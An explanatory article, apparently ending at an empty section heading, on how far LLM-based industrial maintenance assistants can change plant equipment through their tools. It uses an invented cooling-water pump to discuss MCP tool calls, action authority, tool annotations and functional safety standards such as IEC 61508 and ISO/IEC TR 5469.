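# Action boundaries for language-model maintenance assistants: what separates advice from commanding equipment

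## What a maintenance assistant is and how it connects to a plant

A maintenance assistant is a system built on a large language model that helps people diagnose equipment faults and plan and carry out maintenance work. A technician can ask it why a pump is vibrating, have it search ten years of work orders, or show it a photograph of a leaking seal. Some assistants only answer questions, while others can also file a work order, change an alarm limit or send a command to a machine. When an assistant can take such actions, a mistake by the model can lead to a change in the plant. An assistant's action boundary is the approved limit on what it can change without a further human decision, together with the means of enforcing that limit. The boundary usually depends more on the software around the model, and the plant systems that software can reach, than on the model itself.

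Cooling-water pump P-101 is an invented example that will serve from here to the end. Over three weeks its vibration has risen from 2.8 to 4.4 millimetres per second. A controller holds the pump's discharge pressure, the pressure at its outlet, at 4.6 bar, and the plant permits anything from 4.0 to 5.0 bar. The engineers want an assistant for the people who look after the pump, and they have eight tools that they could give it:

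- `search_manual` finds passages in the manufacturer's manual and the site's procedures.
- `read_trend` fetches stored measurements, such as vibration over the past month.
- `summarise_history` collects and condenses the pump's past work orders.
- `draft_work_order` fills in a work order and leaves it for a person to send.
- `submit_work_order` files the order in the maintenance system.
- `change_alarm_limit` moves the value at which an alarm sounds.
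- `write_setpoint` gives the controller a new target for the discharge pressure.
- `start_pump` starts P-101 from standstill.

### What the model receives

A large language model is a neural network that has learned from a large amount of text to continue whatever text it receives. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) explains that engineers usually build in some randomness, so the same input can produce different responses. In an industrial controller, such variation would be a fault. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issued the guidance with eight other agencies, representing seven countries in all.

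Training gives the model a fair general knowledge of centrifugal pumps, but it can only get the current revision of P-101's manual and yesterday's vibration readings from its context, the text and images it processes in one run. The harness, the ordinary software around the model, assembles the context, runs the tools and passes the results back.

Manuals are too long to include in full in the context for every question, so most assistants use retrieval. Software splits the manuals and old work orders into passages and converts each passage into a vector, a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings have vectors close together. When a technician types a question, the software converts it into a vector too and compares it with every stored passage. A common measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, q·p / (|q||p|), where q is the question's vector and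 p is the passage's. The software adds the highest-scoring passages to the context, and the model uses them to write its answer. *Toward Autonomous LLM-Based AI Agents for Predictive Maintenance* (Di Maggio, 2025) reviews several retrieval-based systems, including one by Wang and Li whose answers to real cases were more accurate and specific than those of general-purpose models.

The cosine measures only resemblance, so a paragraph on bearing wear in another pump, or from a superseded edition of the same manual, may score as high as the relevant one. Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Industrial Agentic AI*, therefore attach equipment identifiers, dates and operating conditions to stored records, and allow the search to be limited to the equipment at hand. A past fault at P-101 is useful evidence only if the pump had the same impeller and ran under a similar load at the time.

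Retrieval is also poor at counting. "How often did we replace this seal since 2020?" requires a query over all the records, and five similar passages would give a misleading answer. *An LLM-Agentic Framework for Intelligent Work Order Management in Industrial Maintenance* (2026) uses the query approach. Its agent, CodeReAct, answers questions about work orders by generating code that runs on the data.

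An assistant that also takes images or sound is multimodal. An additional network converts a photograph into vectors that the language model processes alongside the words. One example in Di Maggio's review is Diagnostics-LLaVA, which Kumar and colleagues specialised for pictures of industrial equipment. It returns repair recommendations.

### The tool-call loop

The assistant described so far only turns text and pictures into text. Tools let it do more. In a tool call, the model makes a structured request and ordinary software carries it out. These calls happen in a loop. Suppose a technician asks whether P-101 can run until the weekend.

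1. The harness sends the model the question, its standing instructions and a list of the available tools, with a description of each tool and of the inputs it takes.
2. The model emits a request where it might have emitted an answer: the name `read_trend`, with the arguments "P-101 vibration" and "21 days".
3. The harness reads the request and checks it. Does the tool exist? Do the arguments have the right form? Does this user's assistant have permission, and does the call need a person's approval first?
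4. If the checks pass, a tool server, the program that offers the tool, runs the operation and returns the measurements.
5. The harness adds the measurements to the context and runs the model again. The model may now emit a `search_manual` request for the vibration limits, and the loop goes round once more. It ends when the model produces an answer with no request in it, or when the harness stops it.

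The checks in step 3 are needed because a model's output can be wrong or unusable. *Foundation-Model-Based Agents in Industrial Automation* (Henkel, Gehlhoff and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 88 papers on industrial agents (systems in which a model chooses and carries out actions) and collected 308 mentions of limitations. Seventeen concerned tools that agents misused, or code and structured output that would not run. Another 33 concerned hallucination (plausible but false output) and instability from one run to the next.

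The model produces a short piece of text whichever tool it calls, whether it requests `read_trend` or `write_setpoint` with the value 4.8. The setpoint request affects the pump only when software with the necessary credentials accepts it and carries it out. Two plants can therefore run an identical model and have assistants with entirely different powers.

Until recently, developers connected each assistant to each database or application by hand. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced at the end of 2024, is an open standard for these connections (Di Maggio). The Model Context Protocol overview describes hosts, which are the applications that contain the language model; clients, which are the connectors inside hosts; and servers, which offer tools and data. In the P-101 example, the host and its clients belong to the harness, and an MCP server is a tool server. A July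 2026 release post (Model Context Protocol, 2026) reported close to half a billion downloads a month for the protocol's main developer kits, but that figure covers software of every kind and doesn't show how many factories use the protocol.

The Model Context Protocol's specification page *Tools* (2026) describes how a client finds and runs tools. The client sends the message `tools/list` to get each tool's name, description and input schema, which formally defines the arguments the tool accepts. It sends `tools/call` to run a tool, and the server must validate all inputs. Results can contain text, images, audio or structured data, so the model may receive a picture from a plant camera as well as from a technician's phone.

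The specification classes an out-of-range value as a tool execution error, which it distinguishes from a malformed request. Clients should pass tool execution errors back to the model so that it can correct itself and retry. If the model requests a setpoint of 5.4 bar for P-101 and the server rejects it with the message that the maximum is 5.0, the model may well request 5.0 next. The range check limits the damage, but it would accept this second request without anyone having considered whether 5.0 bar is a good idea for a pump with rising vibration.

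The protocol also does not require human approval of tool calls. Its specification recommends that a human always be able to deny a tool call, but the wording is "should" rather than the "must" that would make this a requirement. The specification also leaves the form of user interaction open. A vendor's statement that its assistant "uses MCP" therefore does not establish whether anyone sees a `write_setpoint` request before it runs.

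### The plant side

Engineers call the equipment at the other end operational technology, or OT. The *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes OT as programmable systems and devices that interact with the physical environment or manage devices that do. One pressure reading at P-101 passes through most of these systems and devices.

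A transmitter on the outlet pipe measures the pressure. The controller, an industrial computer usually called a programmable logic controller (PLC), compares the reading with the setpoint of 4.6 bar and adjusts the pump's speed to reduce the difference. It repeats this many times a minute, using fixed logic that an engineer wrote and tested. A supervisory system, often called SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition), gathers readings from many controllers, displays them to the operators and raises alarms. The historian, a database for measurements over time, stores the reading with its time stamp. If someone decides that the pump needs attention, the job goes into the maintenance management system, which holds work orders, schedules and equipment records.

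Engineers commonly arrange these components by the Purdue model, a hierarchy that runs from level 0, at the machinery, to level 5, in the corporate network. The first two columns below follow the levels in CISA's guidance, and the other two come from the invented example.

| Purdue level | What sits there | At P-101 | Tools that reach it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Sensors and actuators | Vibration sensor, pressure transmitter, pump motor | None directly |
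| 1 | Local controllers | The PLC that holds 4.6 bar | `write_setpoint`, `start_pump` |
| 2 | Supervisory systems and operator screens | Alarm limits and the operators' display | `change_alarm_limit` |
| 3 | Site-wide systems, including historians | Stored vibration and pressure readings | `read_trend` |
| 4 and 5 | Business systems | Manuals and the maintenance management system | `search_manual`, `summarise_history`, `draft_work_order`, `submit_work_order` |

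Real plants are more complicated than this. A setpoint change would often pass through the supervisory system before reaching the controller, and some sites copy historian data to the business network so that people can read it without accessing level 3. Such copies suit language models. According to CISA, language models typically work at levels 4 and 5, potentially on data exported from the OT network, while predictive machine-learning models typically work at levels 0 to 3.

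The level at which the model runs is a weak guide to what the assistant can affect, which depends on its tools and connections. An assistant on a server in the head office, two networks away from a pump, can still change the pump's discharge pressure if someone has given it the `write_setpoint` tool and a route to level 1.

Plants with serious hazards also have a separate safety system, called a safety instrumented system, which has no row of its own in the table. OT Security Notes (2026), a digest of the NIST guide, gives the system's purpose as emergency shutdown. The system performs safety functions, which bring equipment to a safe state or keep it there. At P-101, a pressure switch with its own logic stops the motor if the pressure passes a fixed limit, whatever the PLC is doing. None of the eight tools reaches that switch. The ordinary controls also provide protection through interlocks,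 which block an action unless set conditions hold. An interlock on P-101 prevents a start while the suction valve is closed.

Ren and colleagues propose an architecture in which every command to physical equipment passes through the existing control interfaces and remains subject to such interlocks. This is sound design, and an interlock may block a bad `start_pump` request. But an interlock covers only the conditions its designers foresaw. P-101's valve interlock has no input for detecting a technician's hand on the coupling, and a setpoint of 5.0 bar does not trip any interlock.

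### What the assistants are used for

Most of the documented work of maintenance assistants involves handling information. Ren and colleagues describe agents that combine measurements, alarms, maintenance records and past faults to find the likely cause of a problem, then recommend an inspection or a repair. Di Maggio adds buying spare parts, preparing work orders and maintaining the predictive models, and concludes that the near-term value lies in agents for information and decision support, while greater autonomy depends on better governance, benchmarks and evidence of safety. Companies have already deployed advisory systems of this sort. One is the Condition Insight Agent, which O'Donncha, Zhou and colleagues built to explain an asset's condition from work orders, sensor data and knowledge of how equipment fails (*Evidence-Driven Reasoning for Industrial Maintenance Using Heterogeneous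 Data*, 2026). TechTarget, a trade publication, similarly describes agents in industry as coordinating work more than controlling machines, with limited use in production so far.

Ren and colleagues also rank industrial agents on five levels, from lowest to highest: tool assistance, task execution, expertise in one scenario, autonomy across processes, and self-improvement. The scale is useful for comparing what agents can accomplish, but it is a poor measure of the damage they can do. At the lowest level, an agent retrieves documents and invokes tools on explicit instruction, and a human makes the final decisions. But if the agent has a `start_pump` tool, it can still start a pump by misreading an instruction.

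The closest thing to a count of assistants that go beyond advice comes from Henkel and colleagues, who searched the literature in September 2025. They coded each of the 88 papers they reviewed by the purposes its system served, allowing several per paper. They recorded user assistance in 71 papers, monitoring in 36, diagnosis and fault management in 24, and control in 23. Three quarters of the systems were at the stage of laboratory validation or demonstration, and only eight had evidence close to operational deployment.

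The share of maintenance assistants that command machines is probably lower than 23 in 88. The review excluded systems that only generate text, which are the assistants that only advise. Its sample also ranges from power grids to chip design, and its breakdown by domain explicitly places only four papers under maintenance. A paper can also count under control based only on a simulation. However, the review also undercounts by an unknown amount because it classified systems by their purpose and did not record their permissions. An agent classified under user assistance may have a tool much like `write_setpoint`.

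## Reading, proposing, recording and commanding: what each tool call can change

To work out what the assistant for pump P-101 can change, engineers first sort its tool calls by immediate effect. They then trace each effect through the plant's other software until it stops or a person has to make a decision.

### Four classes of tool call

A reading call fetches data and leaves the source unchanged. A proposing call shows a person a suggested action, and nothing more happens unless that person acts on it. A recording call changes stored information that other people or programs rely on, such as a work order. A commanding call changes the equipment's state, settings or program.

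Research on how people work with machines has long used a similar division. In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) gave designers a basis for deciding which functions of a system to automate, and how far. They argued that this choice matters because automation changes what people do as well as replacing some of it. Their model has four functions: information acquisition (gathering data), information analysis (working out what the data show), decision selection (choosing what to do) and action implementation (doing it). A designer can automate each function to a different degree.

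The P-101 tools fit the two schemes like this:

| Tool | Immediate effect | Class | Function in the 2000 model |
|---|---|---|---|
| `search_manual` | Returns passages of text | Reading | Information acquisition |
| `read_trend` | Returns stored measurements | Reading | Information acquisition |
| `summarise_history` | Returns past work orders in condensed form | Reading | Information acquisition and analysis |
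| `draft_work_order` | Shows a person a completed form | Proposing | Decision selection |
| `submit_work_order` | Adds an order to the maintenance system | Recording | Action implementation |
| `change_alarm_limit` | Alters a setting of the supervisory system | Commanding | Action implementation |
| `write_setpoint` | Gives the controller a new target pressure | Commanding | Action implementation |
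| `start_pump` | Starts the motor | Commanding | Action implementation |

The schemes don't match exactly. Most of the analysis happens inside the model without a tool call, such as when it compares a reading of 4.4 millimetres per second with the limit in the manual. Filing an order and starting a motor both count as action implementation, although a mistaken order is usually much easier to undo. The four classes separate recording from commanding because a record affects equipment only through the people and programs that read it.

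Jamieson and Skraaning, replying to comments by another researcher, Kaber, agree with him that models like the older one may not describe how operators behave in complex systems, and that their predictions can differ from what happens in real plants. That is a good reason not to use the older model to predict what a tired operator will do with an assistant's advice. It is a weaker objection to using the four functions in the table only to name the parts of a job that software takes over.

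The `draft_work_order` row is correct as long as no program treats a draft as an order. Strictly speaking, the call changes a record as well as proposing work, because the draft has to be stored somewhere, often in the maintenance system itself. If that system automatically submitted every draft after 24 hours, the tool would belong with `submit_work_order`.

*How are AI agents used?* (2026) sorted 177,000 public MCP tools into perception, reasoning and action, using a language model to classify them and people to validate its work. Perception tools, which roughly correspond to reading calls, made up 50.6% of the tools but only 31.7% of the downloads, so most downloads were of tools that do something other than read. These figures cover tools from every field and count downloads, not calls. The classification also considered only a tool's direct impact, which leaves out anything that other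 software does afterwards.

### Defining action authority

An assistant's action authority is every change it can bring about without a further human decision. Engineers can work it out in four steps:

1. List every call the assistant can make, meaning each tool with each set of arguments that the tool server accepts. If the standing instructions forbid `write_setpoint` but the harness still runs it, the call stays on the list, because the model may not follow its instructions.
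2. Write down what each call changes directly.
3. Find the software that reacts to those changes and add what it does. Then add what other software does in response, and so on. Stop following a branch where nothing more can happen until a person decides.
4. Collect all the changes.

In symbols, let D be the set of direct changes from steps 1 and 2. For any set of changes S, let R(S) be everything that software and machinery then do without a further human decision. The calculation starts from A₀ = D and repeats

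Aₙ₊₁ = Aₙ ∪ R(Aₙ)

until the set stops growing. The final set is the action authority. R applies to a whole set because some programs react only to a combination, such as an open work order together with a spare part in stock. The result may be too large, since it can combine changes that would never occur together. For a limit on what an assistant may do, that is the better direction in which to be wrong.

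In the definition, a "change" is any difference between what the plant does after the call and what it would have done without it, so preventing an event counts as much as causing one. A "further human decision" is one that someone makes after the call about the specific change, which cannot happen until they make it. An engineer's decision last year to write an automatic rule does not count, because it came before the call.

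A time limit for objections doesn't qualify either. For decision selection, Parasuraman and colleagues set out ten levels of automation. At level 5 the computer carries out its suggestion if a person approves it, and at level 6 the person has a limited time to veto the suggestion before the computer goes ahead. Suppose P-101's harness shows a new setpoint on a screen and applies it after ten minutes unless someone objects. If the operator is at lunch, the pressure changes. The setpoint therefore falls within the assistant's action authority at level 6 and outside it at level 5. (Whether people at level 5 read what they approve is another matter, and belongs with human approval.)

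The underlying idea is computer security's distinction between permission and authority. Karp (2026), in a mailing-list discussion, illustrates it with a service that updates a database. A user with permission to invoke the service also has the authority to make the update if the service makes it in response to the user's request, even if the user's own permissions don't cover the database.

Permissions alone can also overstate an assistant's authority. In *Paradigm Regained*, Miller and Shapiro criticise earlier analyses for considering only the arrangement of access rights. On that basis, researchers had "proven" that one family of systems could not enforce some basic policies, including the revocation of access. Such analyses omit the behaviour of the programs that hold the rights. For example, P-101's tool server might hold a password that opens every setting in the controller, while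 its code passes on only discharge pressure values from 4.0 to 5.0 bar. If the code works and the assistant can reach the controller only through that server, the assistant has far less authority than the password gives the server.

Capability is what the model can do, such as diagnose a worn bearing or write a working controller program. Installing a better model doesn't add to the changes that tool calls can make, but the new model may be more likely to find the unusual ones. This matters most for general-purpose tools. CodeReAct, an agent that answers questions about work orders by running code it has generated, is a reading assistant only if that code runs under an account that can't write to the records or reach other systems. Under an account with more permissions, the code could change the database while answering a question about seals.

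An assistant's autonomy, meaning how long it runs without a person, is also separate from its authority, meaning what it can change. An assistant that checks vibration trends unattended for a month has a lot of autonomy but may have no power to change anything. One that makes a single `write_setpoint` call each time a technician asks has very little autonomy, yet it can change the pressure. *From Code Generator to Engineering Companion* (Kersting and Benndorf, 2026) cites a five-level scale of autonomy by Feng and colleagues, which runs from the user having full control to the user passively observing. Such a scale describes the user's role and would need a separate list of what the agent can reach. Long unattended runs do make errors more likely to spread, because the assistant makes more calls before anyone checks.

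### When other software reacts

`submit_work_order` only adds a row to a database, but calling it can still cause a pump to stop. Suppose the maintenance system gives every priority 1 order the next free slot and sends that slot to the production schedule, and the supervisory system runs the pump's stop sequence when the slot begins. On Thursday the assistant notices the rising vibration on P-101 and files a priority 1 order. At six on Saturday morning the pump stops and whatever it was cooling loses its water, even though no person chose to stop the pump and the assistant never called a tool that stops pumps.

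At that plant, a priority 1 order is a command. At another plant, where a planner has to release every shutdown, the same call with the same credentials only changes a record. A priority 3 order would sit in a queue at either plant. The class of a call therefore depends on its arguments and the plant where it is made, and can't be determined from the tool's name or the vendor's brochure.

In the architecture that Ren and colleagues propose, an agent can update a production schedule or submit a request to operate equipment. They also describe a maintenance agent that reports a machine as unavailable, which prompts a manufacturing agent to revise its schedule. The report remains advice or a record if the revised schedule goes to a person, but if equipment runs from the schedule automatically, the maintenance agent can affect production without any tool that operates a machine.

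The reaction can also come much later. Suppose the engineers give the P-101 assistant a ninth tool, `save_note`, to remember its findings. It writes: "Bearing close to failure. Treat P-101 as unavailable from Friday." Four days later a different agent, which balances the load between pumps, searches the notes and moves the flow to P-102. Despite the delay, the load-balancing agent is software that reacted to the note, so by definition its changes belong in the action authority of the assistant that wrote it. Ren and colleagues include such long-term memory in their architecture, to hold equipment histories, fault cases and operating experience for later tasks.

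The changes a recorded note can cause depend on what acts on it. An ordinary scheduling rule is fixed, so engineers can read it to see what a note could trigger. Another language model may respond to the note in ways that nobody listed, and the only safe assumption is that the note could lead to anything within that second agent's action authority.

If one agent at the plant can start pumps and reads all the shared notes, then on paper every assistant that can save a note can also start pumps. Nobody has ruled out that a note could lead the agent to do so, even if the assumption seems far too pessimistic. The plant can narrow what a note could cause. It could require a person to approve the agent's commands, or replace the free text with a field that accepts only "available" or "unavailable" and feeds a fixed rule. With the fixed rule, engineers could list every reaction to an entry.

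### Effects that are easy to miss

Pump P-101's vibration is 4.4 millimetres per second. Suppose its alarm sounds at 4.5, and a technician asks the assistant to reduce nuisance alarms. The assistant raises the limit to 7.1. The pump runs as before, and the only visible change is one number on a settings page. When the vibration reaches 5.2 the following week, the alarm doesn't sound.

Raising the alarm limit is a command, even though it looks like a change to a record, because the supervisory system is part of the equipment that monitors the pump and the limit is one of its settings. An alarm that would have sounded now doesn't, which is why the definition compares the plant with and without the call. In the terms of Parasuraman and colleagues, the alarm automates information acquisition for the operators, so raising the limit takes information away from the people who would otherwise have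 decided what to do about the bearing. The error is also harder to notice than a wrong setpoint, which produces a pressure reading that someone might question. Whether such a call also makes the assistant safety-relevant depends on what harm the missed fault could cause, and the next section covers the tests for that.

Even a tool that only reads data can slow some controllers. The engineers built `read_trend` to fetch measurements that the historian has already collected, so its requests put no load on the controller, however many there are. A tool that fetched live values directly would add to the controller's load. Some older controllers have little processing power to spare for network traffic, and enough requests can slow their communications or, in a bad design, the control program itself. If the supervisory system requests 40 values every five seconds, the controller supplies eight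 values a second. Ten assistant sessions that each request the same 40 values every second add another 400 values a second.

Read requests change no data, but together they may delay a controller's response to a pressure change, which makes their effect closer to that of a command. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) specification addresses part of this problem by requiring servers to limit the rate of tool calls. The right limit depends on the device, and one that suits a modern database could be far too high for a controller from the 1990s. Engineers who want to treat reading as harmless should read from a copy of the controller's data, and should check that the copying software doesn't query the controller whenever a value is missing.

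### Controller code that a person loads

An assistant that drafts controller code only makes proposals, as long as a person decides whether to load the code. These proposals can have unusually large consequences, because a controller's program determines how a machine behaves from moment to moment and may contain the interlocks that block bad commands.

Kersting and Benndorf, at the German research institute Fraunhofer IOSB-INA, built such an assistant for a Mitsubishi controller. It retrieves the plant's signal list, labels and existing programs so that new code uses the right names. The assistant works at four levels. At the lowest, it only answers questions. At the second, it displays code in the chat when the engineer asks for it. At the third, the engineer starts a compilation, which translates the code for the controller and reports errors. At the fourth, the engineer confirms that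 the code should go to the controller. In their example, on a demonstration plant that sorts metal discs by colour, an engineer asks for a sequence of discs, compiles and deploys the code, chooses to clear the controller's latched values and variable states, and starts the run.

The prototype uses MCP to compile code and control the machine, but the engineer starts both. This differs from the usual use of MCP, whose specification describes tools as "model-controlled", meaning that the model can discover and call them by itself. Having the engineer start these operations keeps the assistant's action authority small. If a developer let the model call the deployment tool directly, that authority would include almost anything the controller can make the machine do, even if the model and the quality of its code stayed the same.

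In this arrangement, a person decides once to load a program that may then run for years. Because a person made that choice, the definition puts everything the program does outside the assistant's action authority. This correctly identifies who decided, but it means a great deal depends on one check.

Successful compilation is weak evidence that a program will do the right thing. Kersting and Benndorf found that the signal list and labels didn't include their machine's layout, so they had to explain to the model where the disc magazines were and that the belt carried discs to the right. A compiler can't detect that a program assumes the wrong belt direction. They accept that checking functional correctness requires hardware tests or expert review. Their own evidence is a demonstration on one small plant, and a quantitative evaluation is still to come.

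Kersting and Benndorf also collect results from earlier code-drafting systems:

- LLM4PLC fed the results of compilers, grammar checkers and formal verification (mathematical checks of a program against stated requirements) back to the model, with guidance from a user. Its success rate on a manufacturing test plant rose from 47% to 72%.
- Agents4PLC automated the process with several cooperating agents. Using GPT-4o, a model from 2024, it produced verifiable code for 68% of easy tasks and 42.3% of medium ones, on a benchmark of only 23 tasks.
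- Spec2Control, which produces graphical control programs from written descriptions, made 98.6% of the required connections correctly across 65 test cases.

These systems attempted different tasks under different measures of success, so the percentages don't form a ranking. Newer models would probably do better on the first two tests. None of the figures measures action authority. A system's authority over a controller depends on whether a person must load every program, not on whether the system drafts correct code 47% or 98% of the time.

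The systems differ in how far each can take its code and when it involves an engineer. In Kersting and Benndorf's comparison of seven systems, three can deploy code to a controller: Spec2Control, a commercial copilot from Siemens, and their own. Spec2Control runs as a batch process and prompts the engineer for input at steps where its confidence is low. An error made with high confidence may therefore trigger no prompt, which makes a separate human decision before deployment even more important.

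### Why a tool's label proves nothing about its effect

Tracing every effect is tedious, and it would be convenient if each tool simply came with a label. MCP has such labels, called tool annotations. Four of them are yes-or-no hints about behaviour:

| Annotation | What it describes | Value if missing | What a client may do with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | Whether the tool leaves its environment unmodified | False | Skip the confirmation if true |
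| `destructiveHint` | Whether a change may destroy something, as opposed to only adding | True | Show a warning if true |
| `idempotentHint` | Whether repeating the same call is safe | False | Retry after a failure if true |
| `openWorldHint` | Whether the tool deals with outside entities | True | Examine the output for untrusted content if true |

According to a March post from the Model Context Protocol project (2026), the defaults are deliberately cautious, so a tool with no annotations counts as one that can change and destroy things. However, many servers provide no annotations, and clients differ in how strictly they apply the defaults. Clients most often use annotations to decide when to ask for confirmation. For example, a client might run a read-only tool from a trusted server without asking, but ask the user before running a destructive one.

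The tool server supplies the annotations for its own tools, so it can mark a tool as read-only even if the tool deletes files. Justin Spahr-Summers, one of the protocol's creators, raised this problem while the annotations were still a proposal, asking how a client could use a flag it couldn't trust. As a compromise, the project called every annotation a hint and required clients to treat annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. The reference page for the protocol's C# developer kit, Model Context Protocol's *Class ToolAnnotations*, states that clients should never base decisions about tool use on annotations from untrusted servers.

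A plant that writes its own tool servers has less reason to worry about deliberately false labels, but an accurate label can still mislead. The developer of `submit_work_order` would correctly set both `readOnlyHint` and `destructiveHint` to false, since the tool adds an order and deletes nothing. A priority 1 order would still stop P-101 on Saturday morning. The developer knows what the tool server does but may never have seen the maintenance system's scheduling rules. The label also applies to the whole tool, so it can't distinguish a priority 1 order from a priority 3 order. As the March post acknowledges, an annotation on one tool can't show the risk that comes from the other tools in the same session.

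The hint about repetition creates a separate problem when a tool is connected to a machine. A developer could reasonably label `start_pump` as safe to repeat, because starting a running pump does nothing. Suppose pump P-101 starts but the confirmation gets lost on the network. A technician sees a leak and stops the pump. The client has received no reply, so it sends the request again, and the pump starts while the technician is bending over it. Retries can also cause trouble with reading tools. When a request to a slow controller times out, the client sends another, and the extra requests make the controller even slower.

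A wrong label can increase an assistant's action authority. If someone mistakenly sets `readOnlyHint` to true for `write_setpoint`, and the client skips confirmation for read-only tools, the assistant can write any setpoint the tool server accepts without human approval. The specification also allows a server's list of tools to change, so an analysis from January may not describe the assistant running in June.

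Developers are trying to improve the labels. The March post listed five open proposals for new annotations or related features, some of which would help a client recognise dangerous combinations of tools. A Model Context Protocol interest group is considering whether annotations should be available at run time and on tool responses. More detailed labels could make prompts clearer and give trusted servers a better way to describe their tools. The labels would still only describe tools, and the March post advises developers to rely on deterministic controls, such as network restrictions, for safety guarantees.

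## When an assistant counts as safety-relevant: standards, official guidance and law

An assistant is safety-relevant if its error or failure could contribute to physical harm, whether or not it can send commands. At P-101, a start request at the wrong moment could crush a technician's hand, while a work order that stops the pump on a Saturday may cost the plant only money. The list of changes an assistant can bring about there doesn't show which could hurt someone. Standards bodies, security agencies and legislators each have tests for something close to safety relevance, but they wrote them to settle different questions, so the same assistant can pass one and fail another.

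### Hazards and safety functions

Functional safety is the part of safety that depends on protective systems working correctly. Its basic standard, IEC 61508 from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), covers electrical, electronic and programmable protective systems. In 2024 the IEC and the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report on AI in functional safety. The Bureau of Indian Standards reissued the text unchanged as *Artificial Intelligence* (2024).

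The report takes its main definitions from IEC 61508. Harm is physical injury, damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. A hazard is a potential source of harm, and risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. Each safety function relates to a specific hazardous event.

That restriction is easy to overlook. P-101's pressure switch guards against a burst outlet pipe but doesn't protect a technician whose hand is on the coupling when the pump starts. The plant relies on lockout for that hazard. The technician disconnects the motor's supply and padlocks the disconnector, and nobody else has the key.

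IEC 61508 ranks the ways of reducing risk. Designers should remove the hazard if they can, then add guards and protective devices, and only then rely on information for users. TR 5469 provides methods for AI in protective devices, but not in the other two steps. Maintenance assistants mostly supply information, so an assistant that explains the lockout procedure for P-101 is helping with safety in a way that TR 5469's methods don't cover.

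### Safety integrity levels

A pressure switch can fail too, for example if its contacts weld together and it can no longer cut the power. IEC 61508 grades safety functions by four safety integrity levels (SILs), each with its own band of failure probability. The measure is the average probability that the function fails when needed if it has to act no more than once a year, and the frequency of dangerous failures per hour if it acts more often or continuously.

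| Level | Probability of failure on demand | Dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

Engineers choose a level by working back from the risk they can tolerate. Suppose the pressure at P-101 would pass the limit once in ten years, and the switch fails on one demand in 200, which is within SIL 2. The switch would then fail to stop an overpressure 0.1 × 0.005 = 0.0005 times a year on average, or once in 2,000 years. If that risk is tolerable, the plant doesn't need a better switch.

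### Why a language model has no such figure

At present nobody can justify giving a language model a place in that table, partly because of where the figures come from. Hardware breaks at random, at rates that manufacturers can measure. Software has what engineers call systematic failures, which come from mistakes in its design rather than from wear. The fault remains until someone changes the design or the way the software is produced.

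IEC 61508 addresses systematic software failures by prescribing how engineers specify, write and check a program, with stricter methods at higher safety integrity levels. These checks need a specification, but TR 5469 points out that machine learning depends less on a specification and more on the data that shape the system's behaviour. No document sets out what a language model should output for every condition P-101 might be in, so an assessor has little to compare the model with.

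Testing might seem to offer a way round this, because if a system passes *n* independent tests without a failure, its failure probability is below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence. Three hundred clean tests, which a harness could run in an afternoon, would then support a claim of SIL 2.

The arithmetic works only if the tests are a fair sample of the situations the model will meet, and for a safety function those situations are rare and odd. For example, a sensor might stick on the same night that someone leaves a valve half closed, when the last work order attributes the fault to a different valve. Nobody has a complete list of such situations to sample from. Running one prompt 300 times tests only one situation, and an attacker who plants an instruction in a manual doesn't choose situations at random. The result also applies only to the model and instructions tested, so the tests have to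 be repeated for each new version from the vendor.

Even with perfect sampling, showing that a function in continuous use has fewer than 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures per hour, the upper limit of SIL 3, is impractical. It would take about 30 million hours without a failure, or some 3,400 years at one pump.

TR 5469 sorts AI technology into three classes by whether suitable safety methods exist. Developers can build and review Class I technology under existing functional safety standards. Those standards only partly cover Class II technology, but additional methods can cover the rest. For Class III, the report identified no methods that would reduce the risk enough. One product can contain several classes. The ordinary code libraries beneath a neural network may be Class I, while deep learning models are more likely to be Class II or III, according to the report.

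Large language models are deep learning models. A small network with one narrow task and a few measured inputs might qualify as Class II, but a general-purpose model that reads free text looks much closer to Class III. Models have improved a great deal since 2024, and a current one would probably give better answers about P-101, but the specification would still be missing. CISA and its partner agencies list the same difficulty in their December 2025 guidance, warning that AI systems may not meet the safety standards that critical infrastructure requires.

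None of this bars AI from controlling equipment. The scope of TR 5469 includes equipment that AI controls and a non-AI safety function keeps safe. If a model chose the discharge pressure for P-101, the plant would make its integrity claim for the pressure switch and wouldn't need one for the model. That claim would cover only overpressure.

### The usage levels of TR 5469

The report's other scale classifies AI by how it relates to a safety function. The report offers this scale as an example, so other bodies may classify AI differently. The cases in the right-hand column are invented.

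| Usage level | Position of the AI | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Inside the safety system, where it can make the function's decisions automatically | A model decides when to trip P-101 |
| A2 | Inside the safety system, without automatic decisions | A model looks for faults in the trip system and reports them |
| B1 | Used only to develop the safety system, for a function that can decide automatically | A model writes the trip logic |
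| B2 | Used only to develop the safety system, for a function that can't decide automatically | A model writes a self-test that only reports faults |
| C | Outside the safety function, but able to affect it indirectly | A model's mistakes cause more trips |
| D | Outside the safety function, and unable to affect it because of segregation and control of the AI's behaviour | A model reads a copy of old measurements |

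The table in TR 5469 assumes that all learning happens during development at levels A1 to C. It allows a system to keep learning in service only at level D, which is also the only level where the report accepts Class III technology. For a language model, much therefore depends on whether a plant can justifiably claim level D.

TR 5469 describes risks and methods, and its successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, will set requirements but isn't finished. The German standards body DIN lists the first part as a project in *Artificial intelligence*, with a scope that covers AI within safety functions, conventional safety functions around AI, and AI as a tool for developing safety functions. The comment period on a committee draft of Part 3, which contains examples, closed on 11 April 2026, according to the project entry for ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence*.

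### Three versions of the P-101 assistant

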